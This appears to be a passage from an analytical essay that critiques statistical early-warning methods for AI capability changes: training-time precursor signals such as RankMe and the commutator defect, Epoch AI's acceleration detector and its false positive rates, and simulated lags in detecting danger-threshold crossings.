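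The signal is RankMe, which measures how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. Accuracy on the hard tasks rose later. Billa reports that the fall preceded the rise in accuracy for every hard task at every model size, a precursor rate of 100%.

That rate is very little evidence about the signal, because RankMe fell at about the same early stage for every task in every model and so was bound to precede anything that a model learned later. At the middle level of difficulty, the models took between 2,600 and 6,900 steps to acquire the three hard tasks. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in every run would have preceded all of these acquisitions. Billa also sorted the tasks into easy and hard by how early the models acquired them, which nearly guarantees the result.

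RankMe also fell in the few cases where a model didn't acquire the capability, such as two-digit multiplication in the smallest model. Billa tested logical deduction on two Pythia models. The one with 2.8 billion parameters reached 50% accuracy at the end of training, while the one with 410 million peaked at 28% and dropped back to 4%. RankMe reached its minimum at step 32 in both, so an observer couldn't have used the fall to predict which model would learn the task.

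For the larger Pythia model, Billa puts the gap between signal and capability at about 49,000 steps. This matches the time from step 1,000, when RankMe had recovered, to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24%. With the 50% threshold that Billa used for the small models, the gap would be about 142,000 steps, but only because accuracy reached 50% later.

Without a false alarm rate, nobody can tell how much an alarm should change their expectations. Suppose half of all runs acquire some capability, and a signal precedes it every time, a precursor rate of 100%. If the signal also appears in all the runs that never acquire the capability, the chance of the capability is still 50% after the signal appears. If it appears in only one in ten of those runs, the chance rises to 91%.

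Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studies a different signal, the commutator defect. Xu applies two training updates in both orders and measures how far apart the resulting parameters are. The alarm is raised when the defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and 20. The event is a test accuracy of at least 98% at three evaluations in a row.

Thirteen runs used SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and 12 of them generalised. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of these and never came in the other, a missed detection. In a second task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, 15 of 16 runs generalised. In Xu's run-by-run results, the alarm came first in all 15, although the text also gives the number as 14.

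Xu emphasises that lead time grows faster than the time to generalisation. In SCAN, lead time is roughly proportional to the time to generalisation raised to the power 1.18, and the fit explains 99% of the variation. But lead time is the generalisation step minus the alarm step, and the alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalisation came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Lead time therefore depends mostly on how long the run took to generalise. Replacing every alarm with one at step 1,000 gives a power of 1.21 and explains 98.5% of the variation in the same 11 runs, so this pattern isn't evidence that the defect carries information about timing.

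The bracket task seems to show a similar pattern at one learning rate, where all three alarms came at step 200 although the runs generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Howe's precursor, by contrast, came later in runs that learned later.

At the highest learning rate, the lead also depended heavily on the rule for τ. In one run, test accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but fluctuated so much that it didn't stay there for three evaluations until step 11,900. The lead is 11,000 steps under Xu's rule but would be zero under a first-crossing rule.

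Xu trained control runs that don't generalise by removing weight decay, which normally keeps a network's parameters small. The comparisons with these controls cover how the parameters move and the direction of the defect, but not the share of controls that would set off the alarm. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the curvature that the defect measures grew 30 to 50 times in such controls, well past the tenfold growth that the alarm rule requires. Those runs would count as false alarms only if the defect also exceeded 20.

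Xu's interventions are stronger evidence that the defect is related to generalisation. Adding noise that increased the defect made SCAN runs generalise about 32% sooner than the fastest ordinary run, and suppressing the updates associated with the defect delayed or prevented generalisation. But even a condition that is necessary for a capability can be present in many runs that never acquire it, so these experiments can't replace measuring a false alarm rate.

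## Experiments that track capability across model releases

Researchers asking whether AI progress has sped up have only one series to study, with a point for each released model plotted against calendar time. They cannot rerun the past few years of AI development, whereas Howe could train thirty models to see when induction emerges. The change they look for is also usually a steeper slope, while the training studies looked for a jump from absent to present.

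Having only one real history makes all three measures harder to estimate. The delay, here measured in months, has at most one observed value, so we can't compute an average. We also can't estimate the false alarm probability from one history, because the detector either raised an alarm before the change or it didn't. Estimating it requires simulated histories, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic they are. The localisation error needs a true change time, and often the only candidate comes from the same scores that the detector uses.

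Reconstructing when a detector would have raised an alarm is hard because old scores change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and recalculates it as new results come in. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, gives Meta's Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, a score of 119.1. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the same model scores 122.6, a difference of about three months of progress at the recent rate. An accurate replay of a live detector would need the scores as they stood on each date.

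### Simulating an acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index and tested whether it could reveal a sudden acceleration. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that the model's score is

σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α sets how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 real scores, they found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

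The simulations use invented capabilities that rise in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rise faster. Benchmark difficulties keep rising at the old rate. The example settings have 600 models spread at random over ten years, 30 benchmarks, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores below 5% or above 95% are discarded. The detector estimates the capabilities from the remaining scores alone, concentrates on the models at the frontier, and fits a line with one bend, whose date it also estimates. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it exceeds a threshold.

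In the case Ho and colleagues illustrate, growth doubles in 2027 and the detector detects the change about three months later. Growth was 0.55 units a year before it doubled, so by then the models are about 0.14 units above the old trend, nearly three times the example noise.

Across the wider set of simulations, a doubling took two to three months to detect when noise was moderate and every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

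The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. An eightfold acceleration adds seven times as much growth as a doubling, so it should open the same 0.14-unit gap in under two weeks. One possible reason is that only about five models appear each month in the example settings. Another is that models whose capability far exceeds the benchmarks' difficulty score above 95%, and the simulation discards those scores.

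### Three months, with 38% false positives

Ho and colleagues also simulated histories in which the growth rate never changed. The detector still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They conclude that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations but needs support from other evidence.

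A slope ratio is very noisy soon after a bend, because the second slope is estimated from few models. Suppose five frontier models appear at even intervals over three months, each with noise of 0.05 units. The slope of a line fitted to those five alone has a standard error of about 0.25 units a year, nearly half the normal growth rate. A detector that also estimates the bend's location will often place it just before the last few models when their scores happen to rise steeply.

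The same noise may explain some of the speed of detection. On real data, Ho and colleagues required a slope ratio of at least 2. If they also used that threshold in the simulations, a true doubling would exactly equal it. With plenty of data, the estimated ratio would settle near 2 and be as likely to fall just below it as just above. A detection after three months would then be partly due to noise that happened to raise the estimate.

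A higher false positive rate also makes an alarm weaker evidence of a real acceleration. The table assumes a 20% prior probability of a real acceleration and a detector that catches every real acceleration.

| False positive rate | Chance that the acceleration is real, given an alarm |
|---|---|
| 14% | 64% |
| 38% | 40% |
| 54% | 32% |

At the average rate, an alarm after three months would still be more likely false than true. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but Ho and colleagues don't report a detection time for one, so how many months of delay a 5% false positive rate would add is unknown.

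The paper also doesn't report how detections before the true break were scored, which could matter a lot. If 38% of the accelerating histories had an early alarm and the rest took 4.8 months on average, the truncated mean would be 3.0 months, while the conditional delay would be 4.8. It's also unclear whether the 38% is a pre-change false alarm probability, because it could count histories with an alarm at any check or only those with an alarm at a single check at the end of the window. The paper doesn't report how far the estimated bend was from the true one either, although this error is easy to compute in a simulation.

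### Lags from a limited testing budget

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) examines how late evaluators would notice that AI had crossed a danger threshold if they couldn't afford enough tests. The trend it studies has no break. The paper builds on a 2024 model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, and uses data from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that it completes half the time.

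Bova projects the horizon in three-month steps from 2025 to 2030, doubling it every seven months. At each step, a simulated system's success rate falls along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as tasks get longer. A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Doubling a task's length roughly doubles the cost of testing it, so the longest tasks use most of the budget, and an evaluator short of money drops them first. If the full range spans six doublings, half the full budget pays for about five. A tenth pays for fewer than three, which leaves only tasks the system usually completes.

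Two estimators then determine whether the system has crossed the threshold. The logistic estimator fits a curve to the results to estimate the time horizon, and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. The other, which is modeled on common practice, adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. It raises an alarm at a score of about 62.5, which a system with a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds would earn on a full evaluation.

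Dropped tasks add nothing to the weighted score, so on a small budget a system must be far better to reach 62.5, and it may never do so. The logistic estimator can be used to extrapolate from shorter tasks to the point where the curve would cross 50%. Bova found substantial lags with the weighted score and none with the logistic estimator, but does not report their length in months.

This comparison favours the logistic estimator, because the simulated systems' success rates follow the same kind of curve that it fits. Bova also keeps the curve's slope fixed, while noting that the slopes in METR's data vary quite a lot. A real system might manage day-long tasks but fail abruptly on longer ones, and the logistic estimator could then raise the alarm too early. Bova doesn't report a false alarm rate.

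Bova defines the lag as the median extra time before detection, counting only the simulations in which detection happens. Suppose a well-funded evaluator detects the crossing in all ten simulations, with a median lag of six months, and a poorly funded one detects it in only three, after three, six and nine months. Both have a median lag of six months, although the second evaluator misses the crossing in seven of the ten simulations. If misses were counted as infinite lags, the second evaluator's median lag would be infinite.

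Stopping the simulation in 2030 makes this worse. METR measured a time horizon of about 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Reaching 2²⁰ seconds from there takes a little over eight doublings, so at seven months each, the crossing comes around the end of 2029. That means the simulation can't record a lag much longer than a year. Longer lags count as misses and drop out of the median. With the four-month doubling time that METR's data suggested from 2024 onward, the crossing would come in late 2027, and the simulation could record much longer lags.

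### Dating the acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real models, it placed a bend in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This is just short of their threshold of 2, so it doesn't count as a detection. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the bend to mid-2024.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change more carefully, using the 17 models that set a new record on the index out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend, fitted two connected lines for each, and chose the date with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

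A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them with the AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8 (lower is better). If someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance, this would be strong evidence of a bend, since independent scatter around a straight line would produce so clear a bend on a given date less than 1% of the time. But the date came from a search over 5,000 candidates, and the AIC counts it as one ordinary parameter, which is probably too small a penalty. Neighbouring candidates give almost the same fit, so the search raises the chance of a false alarm by far less than a factor of 5,000, but the chance is still higher than for a fixed date. Epoch AI could measure it by running the whole search on simulated straight-line histories, as Ho and colleagues did for their detector.

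Epoch AI resampled the real dataset 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how often a bend would appear by chance, because if the real data bent by chance, most datasets drawn from it would bend too.

Resampling gives a 90% interval for the date of the bend from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, or 17 months. The bend is the point where two lines cross, and their slopes differ by only about 7 points a year, so an error of one point in the height of either line near the crossing moves the date by about seven weeks. Unlike a jump in the average, a bend becomes easier to date as data accumulate on both sides, provided that growth is linear on each side.

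The usual explanation for the acceleration is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, after the interval ended. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, raises a similar objection. A fit there puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, and several models without this kind of reasoning already lie on that trend.

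The early date may come from forcing the two lines to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth. Two connected lines can't show a jump, so the steeper one has to start early.

Epoch AI's latest analysis, which uses index data from 1 September 2026, no longer estimates a break date. It separates reasoning models from other models and fits a line to the record-setters in each group. The slopes are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other. If extended backward, the lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model existed. An estimated break date in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with an actual change in September 2024.

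Sorting by type avoids part of the circularity because the date comes from outside the scores. New releases are a better test because they were not in the data that suggested the bend. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on the index rose by 7.4 points. The slope after the 2024 bend predicts a rise of 7.6 points over those six months, and the slope before it predicts 4.1. This check is rough because both endpoints are record-setters. It supports the faster growth but does not show when it began.

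Keeping only record-setting models can also hide evidence that a jump was temporary. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's check of its own models against a line fitted to eight earlier releases. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, but the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 points above it, within the usual error. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and didn't affect the slope ratio.

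Capabilities may not have accelerated at a single date. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and scores their predictions of later releases, mainly those in the next six months. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's web summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also warns that real accelerations may be more continuous than the simulated one. If so, the experimenter would have to choose τ, as with a gradual rise during training.
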